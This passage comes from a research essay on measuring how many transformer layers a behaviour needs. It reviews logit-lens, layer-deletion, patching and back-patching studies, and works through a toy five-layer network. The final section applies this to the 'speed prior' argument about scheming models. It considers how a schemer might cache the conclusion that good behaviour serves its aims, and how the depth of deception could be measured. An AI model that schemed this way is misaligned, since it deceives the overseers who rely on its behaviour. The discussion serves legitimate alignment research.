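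- the layer at which the average cosine similarity between contributions and the stream turns from negative to positive
- the layer at which the KL divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final one falls below half of its maximum
- the layer at which the top five tokens of the logit lens first share more than 30 percent with the final top five

| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
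|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) | Cosine similarity | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| | KL divergence | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| | Top-five overlap | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | Cosine similarity | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| | KL divergence | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| | Top-five overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth is largely the same for all three tests. In these two models, no measure changes by more than three layers between tests, and sometimes the depth falls as the tests get harder. But for Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, the three measures put the effective depth at layers 46, 57 and 59. The choice of measure therefore changes the estimate about four times as much as the choice between everyday scenes and competition mathematics. By one measure 18 layers could be spared, and by another only 5.

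They also conclude that effective depth stays a roughly constant share of the stack as models grow, and that training on long reasoning does not increase it. The reasoning version of the 32B model had slightly lower values on GSM8K than the base model (42, 55 and 58), which supports the claim about training. The results fit the claim of a constant share less well. On HellaSwag, the change came at 75 percent of the stack in the 1.5B base model and 95 percent in the 32B one, by the KL measure. The two smallest base models were also specialized in mathematics, so size is not the only difference.

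Hu and colleagues say that the logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable. For the 1.5B reasoning model, the KL measure gave layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 24 on AIME24 and layer 1 on GSM8K. A threshold set at half of the maximum can produce such jumps. Suppose the KL divergence after the six layers of a small model is 12, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 0. The threshold is 6, and the divergence first falls below it at layer 5. If the value after layer 1 were 20, the threshold would be 10 and the effective depth would be layer 3, even though the values from layer 2 on are the same.

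Tests as different as HellaSwag and AIME24 also differ in ways unrelated to difficulty. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) studies this problem by disturbing the first or last third of a model's layers on two collections of text and comparing the damage. An apparent difference in depth can come from the mix of tokens the model has to predict. Suppose that disturbing the late layers raises the loss by 0.5 on content words and by 0.1 on function words in any text. The average loss then rises by 0.26 on a text with 40 percent content words and by 0.34 on one with 60 percent. The second text seems to rely more on late layers, although the effect on each kind of word is the same in both.

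The study suggests comparing tokens of the same kind and separating those the intact model predicts correctly from those it does not. In one of its comparisons, a difference remained among content words because the collections differed in how many of them the model already predicted correctly. Easy and hard problems also differ in how many tokens the model predicts correctly.

### Hops in successive layers

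Two-hop questions give a cleaner test because an experimenter can search for the answer to the first lookup. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. The study tested six Llama and Pythia models on questions for which the model knew the first fact. To rule out lucky guesses, it excluded questions that the model could also answer with the song or the word "performer" left out.

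They read the stream with Patchscopes, a method that takes a vector from one prompt, inserts it into another prompt that asks the model to describe an entity, and lets the model continue. For questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity (John Lennon in the example) first became readable at the end of the song's name, at layer 8.9 on average. The final answer first became readable at the last token of the question, at layer 13.5 on average. The order was the same in all six models, with average gaps of 3.6 to 9.2 layers.

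This is evidence that the models do some steps one after another. Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the song's name to the last token and looked for the bridge entity at the last token. In 78 to 97 percent of correctly answered questions, at least one of their methods detected relevant information moving between these two positions, mostly in the middle layers. When models knew both facts but still failed, the bridge entity usually appeared later than in successful cases. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failed cases and layer 8.9 in successful ones.

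The averages are limited evidence because they come from different sets of questions. Among the questions that Llama 3 8B got right, Patchscopes found the bridge entity in 46 percent and the answer in 74 percent, so many questions contributed to only one of the averages. At the last token, the bridge entity became readable slightly later than the answer (layer 14.3 compared with 13.5). The model might not need the bridge entity there if it has already done the necessary processing at an earlier token, but in a simple chain of two lookups, the bridge entity should become readable first.

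*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) extends the test to questions with up to four hops, using Patchscopes on GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and on Llama 3. On two-hop questions, GPT-J followed the expected order at the last token, with the bridge entity at layer 7.8 and the answer at 8.4. On four-hop questions, Llama 3 completely reversed the order. The answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the three bridge entities at layers 6.1, 13.2 and 19.4, starting with the one closest to the answer. The answer also did not appear later in Llama 3 when there were more hops. It appeared at layer 10.1 with two hops, 4.6 with three and 4.2 with four.

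A model seems unlikely to make four lookups by its fourth layer. It may have learned to associate the words of the question with a likely answer, a shortcut that the filtering in the earlier study was meant to exclude. Patchscopes may also make an answer look readable too early, because the model continues to process the inserted vector in the second prompt. If layer 4 has only gathered the information needed for an answer, the layers that run afterward may complete it. Either way, the first layer at which Patchscopes can read an answer is a doubtful measure of how much depth the answer took.

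The successive hops that Biran and colleagues found can be consistent with the flat depth scores on MQuAKE, because the depth score counts only a layer's effects on later tokens. If the model resolves the last hop at the position where it is about to write the answer, that work directly affects the prediction at that position, and the score excludes this effect. The model may not need that work to predict the rest of the answer, since by then it can use the first part of the name. The score would then reflect the first hop and largely miss the last one.

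### Family stories with a known number of steps

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* avoids this problem by using one-token answers. Each test story describes a chain of 2 to 10 family relations. A short one might say that Ann has a son called Ben and Ben has a sister called Cleo, and end with "Therefore, Cleo is Ann's". The model has to continue with one of 14 relations, in this case "daughter". The study used 100 stories of each length and pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. It argues that Hu and colleagues could not have detected differences well because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens.

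According to the logit lens, most of the smaller models began to favor the right relation at the same layer regardless of story length. But in Phi-4-reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on short stories than on long ones. The study calls this limited evidence that larger models need less depth for easier problems.

The right answer can also appear late in the logit lens because its signal is weak, even if the computation isn't long. Suppose that from layer 20 on, each layer raises the right answer's score by 1 relative to its strongest rival. If the answer starts 2 behind, it takes the lead at layer 22 or 23. On a harder problem where it starts 5 behind, it takes the lead at about layer 25, though the layers do the same work in both cases.

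The study therefore also used activation patching. The researchers changed one relation in a story, which changed the model's answer, and then restored the original vector at one token and one layer to see whether the original answer came back. In longer stories, information about the changed relation generally began spreading to later tokens at an earlier layer. It also reached the final token at an earlier layer when all the relations were between siblings, but not when the relations were more varied. The models seem to handle longer chains by starting at an earlier layer rather than by finishing at a later one.

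If that is how models use more layers for harder problems, the depth score would fall as problems get harder. Going from effects of (0, 0, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 1, 1) doubles the number of layers in use but lowers the score from 3.5 to 2.5. This is only a possibility, because the patching results and the depth score measure different things, but it means a flat score doesn't rule out harder problems using more layers.

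The number of relations in a story also overstates how many steps depend on one another. According to the study, adding a sibling to the chain usually doesn't change the answer. A network can combine relations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes one round for two relations and three rounds for eight. This doesn't work for factual lookups like those in MQuAKE, because the model cannot look up a person's spouse before it identifies the person.

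### Training can change how much depth a model uses

Csordás and colleagues also trained small models (244 million parameters) from scratch on arithmetic problems, and found that later steps did use more depth in these models. Some were standard transformers, and others were MoEUTs, which reuse the same weights at several depths so that what they learn in lower layers is also available in higher ones. Some models were trained to predict both the questions and the answers, and others only the answers.

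In residual erasure tests, every model used more depth for later steps of a calculation, though the increase varied widely. A standard transformer trained to predict the questions as well as the answers left most of its second half unused, much like the large language models. When trained only on answers, it used many more layers. Csordás and colleagues suggest that trying to predict an unpredictable question takes up capacity the model could otherwise use to work out the answer. MoEUT models used more of their layers even when they learned to predict the questions.

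This evidence is thin because it comes from inspecting four example problems by eye. But it makes it less likely that the results were flat because transformers of this kind cannot learn to use more depth for longer calculations. Using more depth also coincided with higher accuracy on problems longer than those in training. On one set of such problems, training only on answers raised the standard transformer's accuracy from 41 to 48 percent and the MoEUT model's from 36 to 63 percent.

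Fine-tuning an existing language model changed less. Csordás and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B for 10,000 steps on the same kind of arithmetic. The combined skipping results suggested that later layers had become much more important, but in individual problems the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer, and the model still used the numbers in parallel.

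The family-story study got a clearer effect by fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. Models with all their weights trained reached the answer to longer stories in later layers, as expected if they worked step by step. But they lost their general ability to predict text and did badly on stories longer than those in training. Models with only small trained additions to their attention weights kept their language ability and coped with stories of 11 to 15 steps, but the logit lens showed them solving short and long stories at similar depths. In both cases, patching showed that longer stories took up more layers.

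A general language model uses the same layers for every kind of text, and its lowest layers combine tokens into words. This may leave fewer layers for long chains of inference than the model's total depth suggests. A model trained only on family stories doesn't have to handle other text, so the number of layers it uses for those stories is a poor guide to how many a general model would use.

How a model reaches its full size also matters. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters by starting with few layers and repeatedly inserting copies of four layers from the middle of the stack. The copies then trained separately from the originals. One version, MIDAS, copies an existing block of four, and another, LIDAS, copies the four layers around the exact middle.

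The grown models had higher depth scores than ordinarily trained ones on both MATH and MQuAKE. Kapl and colleagues also used the tuned lens to read answers to a small reasoning task from every layer of the 24-layer 1.7B models. The ordinary model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Both kinds predicted ordinary text equally well, but accuracy on math word problems was 13.8 percent with ordinary training, 16.1 percent with MIDAS and 18.6 percent with LIDAS.

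Models with higher depth scores did not always reason better. Kapl and colleagues also tested LayerNorm Scaling, which adjusts the normalization in each layer so that deep layers learn more. The 1.7B model trained this way had a lower depth score than the ordinary one and did worse on word problems, at 11.0 percent. But on a set of simple reasoning tasks, such as copying words and tracking the values of variables, it scored 44.4 percent, compared with 34.8 for the ordinary model and 40.9 for MIDAS. Kapl and colleagues also compare training methods, so their results do not establish that the grown models use more layers for harder problems than for easier ones.

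### Running some layers twice

If a hard question needs more steps than a model's layers provide, giving the model extra layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They recorded the residual stream at one token after a high layer, then ran the model again and inserted the recorded vector at the same token after a lower layer. In a 32-layer model, moving the vector from layer 20 back to layer 10 sends it through layers 11 to 20 a second time, so the longest chain of layers behind the answer grows from 32 to 42.

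Depending on the model and the token, back-patching produced the right answer to 32 to 66 percent of the questions that models had failed despite knowing both facts. Biran and colleagues take this as evidence that the second hop often starts too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact it needs. The limit would then come from the order in which the network stores its knowledge as much as from its total depth, since a hop that begins at layer 15 cannot use a fact stored only in layer 8.

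The success rates are upper limits, because they count a question as solved if any combination of layers works. A 32-layer model has 496 ways to insert one layer's output into a lower layer. Some of these attempts could produce the right answer by disturbing the model, without completing an interrupted chain. Testing how often 496 arbitrary disturbances of similar size fix an answer would show how much of the effect is due to the extra layers. The pattern of successes supports the extra-layers explanation, since at the last token they were most common when the vector came from a high layer and went into a low one.

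*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) searches, for each input, for a sequence of layers that gives the right answer, allowing layers to be skipped or repeated. In most models, the share of solvable inputs that needed skipping or repetition grew with the difficulty of the dataset. Accuracy also rose with the number of layers run, at every level of difficulty. The paper concludes that harder inputs often require more computation inside the model.

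Part of this pattern would appear even if harder problems didn't use more layers. Allowing more repetition adds layer sequences to the search without removing any, so the chance that at least one gives the right answer cannot fall. The normal layer order also fails more often on harder inputs, so a larger share of the solved ones will need a different order. The search shows that some inputs become solvable when layers are repeated, but this doesn't mean that the intact model uses more of its layers on them.

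One model, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, did not follow the trend with difficulty. The study attributes this to a mismatch between the datasets' difficulty labels and how hard the problems were for this model. The same mismatch could hide a real trend in any experiment that sorts problems by such labels, including the one on MATH.

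## Can the depth of one behavior be isolated?

Layer deletion can set an upper limit on the number of layers a behavior needs, but it can rarely show that the behavior needs that many. How useful the limit is depends on which meaning of needed depth it applies to.

### What success and failure prove

If a model still shows a behavior after some of its layers are deleted, without any repair, the remaining layers are sufficient for that behavior, and the smallest sufficient set can be no larger. Naim and colleagues could remove between 1 and 10 layers on most of their benchmarks without lowering accuracy, so each shortened model gives an upper limit on the number of layers its task needs. Their greedy search may have missed smaller sets, but a better search could only lower the limit. The score needs to be measured on questions that did not guide the search, because the best of many deletions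 can look good by luck.

Showing that the limit is exact is much harder. To prove that a 32-layer model needs at least 20 of its layers, an experimenter would have to show that every smaller set fails, and there are about 347 million sets of 19 layers alone. Even a complete search would only show that the trained weights fail when layers are removed, perhaps because the remaining layers receive unfamiliar inputs.

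The size of a sufficient set is also an upper bound on the number of layers a network needs for the behavior. Repair does not invalidate this bound, because a repaired model is still a network of the shorter length that has the behavior.

A limit in layers translates into a limit in elementary steps. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth as roughly

L × (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17)

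where L is the number of layers, d the length of the residual stream's vector, S the number of tokens in the text, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With d = 4,096 and S = 8,192, each layer accounts for 48 + 13 + 17 = 78 steps. If 20 of a model's 32 layers are enough for a behavior, the limit for that behavior falls from 2,496 steps to 1,560. It does not fall for the model as a whole, because the shortened model behaves differently on other inputs.

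Such limits can be loose. For the Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gives depths about 28 percent higher than their hand calculations, which use shallower arrangements of the same arithmetic.

Deletion reveals least about serial depth, because the intact network may use a longer chain of steps than the shortened one.

### An example with five layers

A small network shows how far apart these quantities can be. It receives two whole numbers x and y, each from 1 to 5, and has to answer "yes" if x² + y² is greater than 20. Its five layers run in the order A, E, B, C, D and have no normalization:

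- A reads x and writes x² to one coordinate of the stream.
- E reads y and writes y² to another.
- B adds these two squares and writes the sum to a third coordinate.
- C and D are identical. Each adds 1 to the output coordinate if the sum is greater than 20.

The network answers "yes" if the output coordinate ends above 0.5. There are 25 possible inputs, and "yes" is right for 12 of them.

| Layers deleted | Right answers out of 25 |
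|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| A | 18 |
| E | 18 |
| B | 13 |
| C | 25 |
| D | 25 |
| C and D | 13 |

Without A, the sum is just y², so the network outputs "yes" only when y is 5 and misses seven cases. Without B, or without both C and D, it always outputs "no".

Deleting one layer at a time identifies three layers as necessary, A, B and E. The minimum sufficient set has four layers, because the network also needs either C or D. The serial depth is three, because the longest chain runs from A or E through B to C or D. All five layers are active, because each adds something to the stream on some inputs.

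Deleting layers one at a time gives an estimate of three, which matches the serial depth only by coincidence. This method counts both A and E, which could run at the same time, and misses the last step of the chain. A network built from scratch could do the task in three layers or fewer, because one layer could square both numbers at once.

A behavior can fail when a layer is deleted even if it does not need that layer. Suppose a sixth layer, F, comes after B and always adds 10 to the sum, and C and D compare the result with 30 instead of 20. Deleting F leaves C and D comparing the plain sum with 30, and the number of right answers falls to 19. By that test the network needs F, even though F does the same thing for every input. The answers go wrong because C and D had only received sums that included the extra 10.

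### Finding the chain

Swapping A and E leaves all 25 answers right, because neither layer reads what the other writes and the stream is the same after both have run. Deleting either one makes seven of the answers wrong. The two tests together show that the network needs both layers but not in any particular order.

Swapping E and B does change the result. B then runs before y² has arrived, so it writes only x², and the number of right answers falls to 18. This shows that B uses what E supplies.

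A swap that leaves the answers unchanged is harder to interpret. If C runs before B, it reads a sum of zero and adds nothing, but D still reads the right sum, and all 25 answers are right. The order of B and C therefore appears not to matter, although C depends completely on B. To detect this dependence, the experimenter has to look at what C adds to the stream, which drops from 1 to 0 on every input where the answer is "yes".

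Swaps also test only neighboring layers. The local test of Csordás and colleagues, which removes one layer's contribution from the input of one later layer, works for any pair. In Llama 3.1 70B, when they counted only effects on later tokens, they found a few strongly linked pairs, not always close together. In the five-layer network, the test would show links from A to B, from E to B, and from B to both C and D. The longest path through these links has three layers, so the serial depth is three.

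In a real model, the longest path depends on how strong a link must be to count. Normalization alone gives almost every layer a slight influence on every later one, so with a threshold near zero the longest path would run through the whole stack. A path may also join unrelated links. For example, layer 10 might pass layer 15 information about punctuation, while layer 15 passes layer 22 information about a sum. A path is therefore a list of candidates, and confirming it requires testing whether changing the information at one end changes the answer at the other.

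### Choosing a score and a control

Estimating the depth one behavior needs requires a definition of the behavior that a program can score. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* shows how much the definition can matter. In its tests of Phi-4-reasoning on the longest family stories, the logit lens gave the right relation as its top prediction in up to 50 percent of cases at intermediate layers, but in only 10 percent at the last layer, where the top prediction was often a fill-in blank. A possible partial cause given in the paper is that the prompts lacked the format the model had learned. The full model mostly fails if the behavior is defined as writing the right relation. The paper also measured whether the model ranked the right relation first among the 14 possible ones, and under that definition a blank as the top prediction does not count as a failure.

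The next step is to choose a control task that shares everything with the behavior except the part of interest. In the story of Ann, her son Ben and his sister Cleo, the model has to complete "Therefore, Cleo is Ann's" with "daughter". A control could keep the story and end with "Therefore, Ben is Ann's". The model still has to read the story, recognize that the answer is a family relation and answer in one token, but it no longer has to combine two relations.

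Much of a raw layer count would reflect computation that the behavior shares with the control. In every pretrained model the family-story study tested, the logit lens put very high probability on family relations from a layer about two thirds of the way up onward. Before that layer, the model would do the same work to recognize what kind of answer is due when given the control.

The control is imperfect because the model can copy "son" from the story. Rewording the story to say that Ann is Ben's mother would prevent copying, but the model would then have to reverse the relation, which is an extra step. Using two or three controls would show how much the estimate depends on the choice of control.

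Both tasks should have answers of the same length, because longer answers make any layer look more important. If the model fails the control task with a given set of layers, that set is uninformative about the behavior and can be set aside.

Subtracting the sizes of two minimum sufficient sets can still mislead. Suppose the control needs 11 layers and the behavior needs 16, but the two sets share only 9. The sizes differ by five, yet seven of the behavior's layers are absent from the control's set. It is cleaner to find the smallest set sufficient for both tasks and subtract the size of the smallest set sufficient for the control. If the set for both tasks has 17 layers, the behavior needs six layers beyond the control's 11.

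### Searching, and replacing what is missing

The search is practical for models of moderate size. Naim and colleagues report one to two GPU-hours per task for Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 to 1,500 questions. A greedy search can miss the best set, though not always by much. When Su and colleagues included the linear repair in a greedy search, it found the exact optimum at every size they checked in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B, and came within 0.2 percent of the best perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.4 percent in Gemma-3-4B. Greedy search without repair found the optimum less often, so it is worth repeating from several starting points.

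The experimenter also has to choose what replaces a deleted layer, and should try more than one option. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding the parts of a network responsible for a behavior, reports several checks instead of a single number because the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of search methods.

In the five-layer network, replacing A's output with its average, 11, gives 19 right answers, compared with 18 when the output is set to zero. Replacing it with A's output on a randomly chosen input gives 17 on average. The choice of replacement matters much more for C. Zeros and averages both leave all 25 answers right, because D still does C's work. But C's output from a random other input sometimes adds a 1 where the answer should be "no", and D cannot cancel it, so about 19 answers are right. By this random-input test, the network needs all five layers, and C looks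 almost as important as A.

The estimated depth depends on what replaces the removed layers' outputs and on how many correct answers are required. If the network has to answer all 25 inputs correctly, the minimum sufficient set has four layers with zeros or averages and five with random outputs. If 18 correct answers are enough, the set has three layers with zeros and four with random outputs. A report on this network should therefore give a range of three to five layers, with the conditions for each figure.

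One way to deal with the layers that every behavior shares is to replace the missing layer's output with its output on the control task, which uses the same story with the control's ending. The replacement still supplies what both tasks have in common, such as word pieces joined into words, so only what differs between the tasks is lost. The family-story study used the same principle in its patching experiments, where the two versions of a story differed only in one relation, which was swapped for another of the same gender.

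*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes a stricter version, called causal scrubbing, that tests a claim about what a layer does. For example, if the claim is that a component detects whether its input is even, the method replaces the component's output on one even input with its output on another. If the claim is right, the model's answer should stay the same. In the five-layer network, if B matters only through the sum, its output on (3, 4) should be able to replace its output on (4, 3), and it can. When a layer's job is known, this separates damage to that job from damage caused by an unfamiliar input.

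### Checking the method on models with a known answer

A depth estimate for Llama can't be checked against the true value, which is unknown. Models built to carry out a known program would allow such a check. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to attention and MLP steps. The compiler places each operation according to the longest path of operations leading up to it, so the dependencies between steps are known in advance.

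One of their programs computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP step marks each "x", and an attention step then averages the marks. Because the stack has to start with attention and end with an MLP, the compiled model has two layers, and the attention step of the first and the MLP step of the second do nothing. Deleting whole layers should therefore show that both layers are needed, while deleting single steps should show that only two of the four are. In a program that sorts numbers, three of the four steps do work.

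Even here, the choice of test inputs matters. Deleting the MLP step that marks each "x" leaves every mark at zero, so the model outputs a fraction of zero. That is the right answer for any text without an "x", and a test using mostly such texts would make the step look unnecessary.

*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 programs with their compiled weights, which is enough to test whether a depth estimate rises with the true number of steps. Nobody seems to have published a layer-deletion test on compiled models of this kind.

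A good result on compiled models would not show that the method works on ordinary ones, because compiled models lack most of what makes deletion hard to interpret. They have no normalization, and each variable has its own part of the residual stream. *InterpBench* (2024) notes that most of their weights and activations are zero. It instead trains transformers to follow a known program, so that their weights and activations resemble those of ordinary models. A harder test would use models like these, some with duplicate layers like C and D, and check whether the method still finds the right chain.

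### Models trained on a fixed number of steps

Ordinary training on an artificial task can also produce models with a known answer. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The models had to answer questions that chain two, three or four of these facts, in a single token and without writing out any steps. The number of layers required grew linearly with the number of facts in the chain. In a model trained on four-fact questions, probes and patching showed that it computed the intermediate people in order, from lower layers to higher ones. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound which suggests that this growth in depth may be unavoidable for transformers.

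These models would be good test cases for deletion because the estimate should rise by about the same number of layers for each added fact. They are less clean test cases than compiled models because training can leave layers that the task doesn't need, as it did in Naim and colleagues' single-task transformer.

The number of steps in a task is not always enough to work out how many layers it needs. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) calculates that a transformer with L layers can follow a chain of up to (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps in its task, which is 1 step for two layers, 4 for three and 13 for four. In its experiments, a three-layer model's accuracy dropped to 25.1 percent on chains of five steps, one more than the formula allows.

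Exponential and one-to-one growth can both be right. A model can combine links given in the prompt in parallel, so the number of links it can follow grows exponentially with depth, but it has to look up stored facts one after another, so that number grows one-to-one with depth. A test on models with a known number of steps therefore also has to establish whether they learned to chain links from the prompt or stored facts.

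### Locating a fact and editing it

A method may find the right layers and still not predict what happens when someone changes them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* using causal tracing, which restores layer outputs instead of removing layers. It corrupts the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" with random noise, so the model no longer answers "Seattle". It then restores the MLP outputs of a few neighboring layers, normally five, from a run without the noise and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. The layers that restore the most probability are taken to hold the fact.

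"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) applied causal tracing to 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. It then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where the tracing effect is largest. At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

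ROME succeeded at almost every layer, so the 94.7 percent does not mean that the choice of layer mattered greatly. Its average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. Much of the variation must therefore come from the last layer. More importantly, edits worked in layers where tracing found no sign of the fact.

Hase and colleagues then made the editing task more like tracing by keeping the noise in the prompt and editing the model to restore the right answer. Tracing results did correlate with editing success in this version, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

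Something similar happens in the five-layer network. Adding 10 to B's output would make the network say "yes" more often, although B holds no threshold and the comparison takes place in C and D. To change an answer, an edit only has to affect some point on the path to the output. Hase and colleagues did not delete layers, so their result bears on depth estimates only by analogy. It suggests that finding which layers a behavior passes through does not reveal which layers could produce it, and the second question matters for the smallest number of layers any network would need.

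### What depth estimates mean for the speed prior

According to the speed-prior argument, training might disfavor a scheming model because working out that it should behave well takes extra computation. Deletion measures what computation a trained network uses, but the argument is about whether training penalizes that computation.

Standard training does not penalize a network for using a layer, because the architecture fixes the number of layers, and therefore the running time, before training begins. If training minimized the number of layers in use, networks would not keep duplicates like C and D. Many trained models can lose layers with little damage, which suggests that they have idle depth that extra reasoning could occupy without adding running time.

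Dependent steps could use up scarce depth, because they need successive layers and other work already takes up part of the stack. The ten steps of reasoning that use about 0.1 percent of the compute in Carlsmith's 1,000-layer network might take a much larger share of its depth. In the two-hop experiments of Biran and colleagues, the answer became readable 3.6 to 9.2 layers after the intermediate result, depending on the model. At that pace, ten dependent steps would take 36 to 92 layers, which is about 4 to 9 percent of Carlsmith's network and more layers than Llama-3.1-8B has. Those experiments measured fact lookup, and a practiced line of reasoning could be much faster, so these figures show only that the share of depth can be many times the share of compute.

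Longer chains may also be harder to learn. In Yao and colleagues' experiments with 500 invented people and 20 kinds of relation, models needed ten times as many training questions for three-fact chains as for two-fact chains, and a hundred times as many for four-fact chains. Introducing easier questions first considerably reduced the extra data needed but didn't eliminate it. Yao and colleagues attributed most of the increase to the number of possible combinations of relations. When the first two relations were the same in every four-fact question, the smallest amount of training data was enough. Length alone may therefore require little extra data, but a model could also have memorized the two fixed relations as one, which would have shortened the chain.

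A scheming model might avoid a long chain of reasoning in the same way. If it had stored the conclusion that good behavior serves its aims, it would not have to work this out again at every token, and recalling it could take a single lookup. Models that reason in text can also spread a long chain over many tokens. Training can penalize the length of that text, so in such models the pressure for speed may act more on the number of tokens than on the number of layers.

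The argument would change for a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times. According to Sheffield and colleagues, its depth is the depth of one loop multiplied by the number of loops. Some designs let the number of loops vary from input to input. A behavior that needed more depth would then take longer to run, and training could penalize it directly.

Measuring the depth of deception itself would require a model that deceives reliably in a test, and a control in which the same model gives the same kind of answer with no reason to deceive. If the model still deceived with only a few of its layers, deception could not need much extra depth, and the argument from scarcity would weaken. If deleting layers stopped the deception, it would be unclear whether the model had lost the reasoning that leads it to deceive or only the ability to notice when deceiving would help it.

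A high estimate would not be enough for the speed-prior argument either. The argument depends on the difference in depth between a schemer and a model that behaves well for other reasons, since that model also uses layers to decide what to do. Deleting layers from the schemer can measure only the schemer's depth. The control gives the other model's depth only if a schemer with no reason to deceive computes its answers the way a well-meaning model would.
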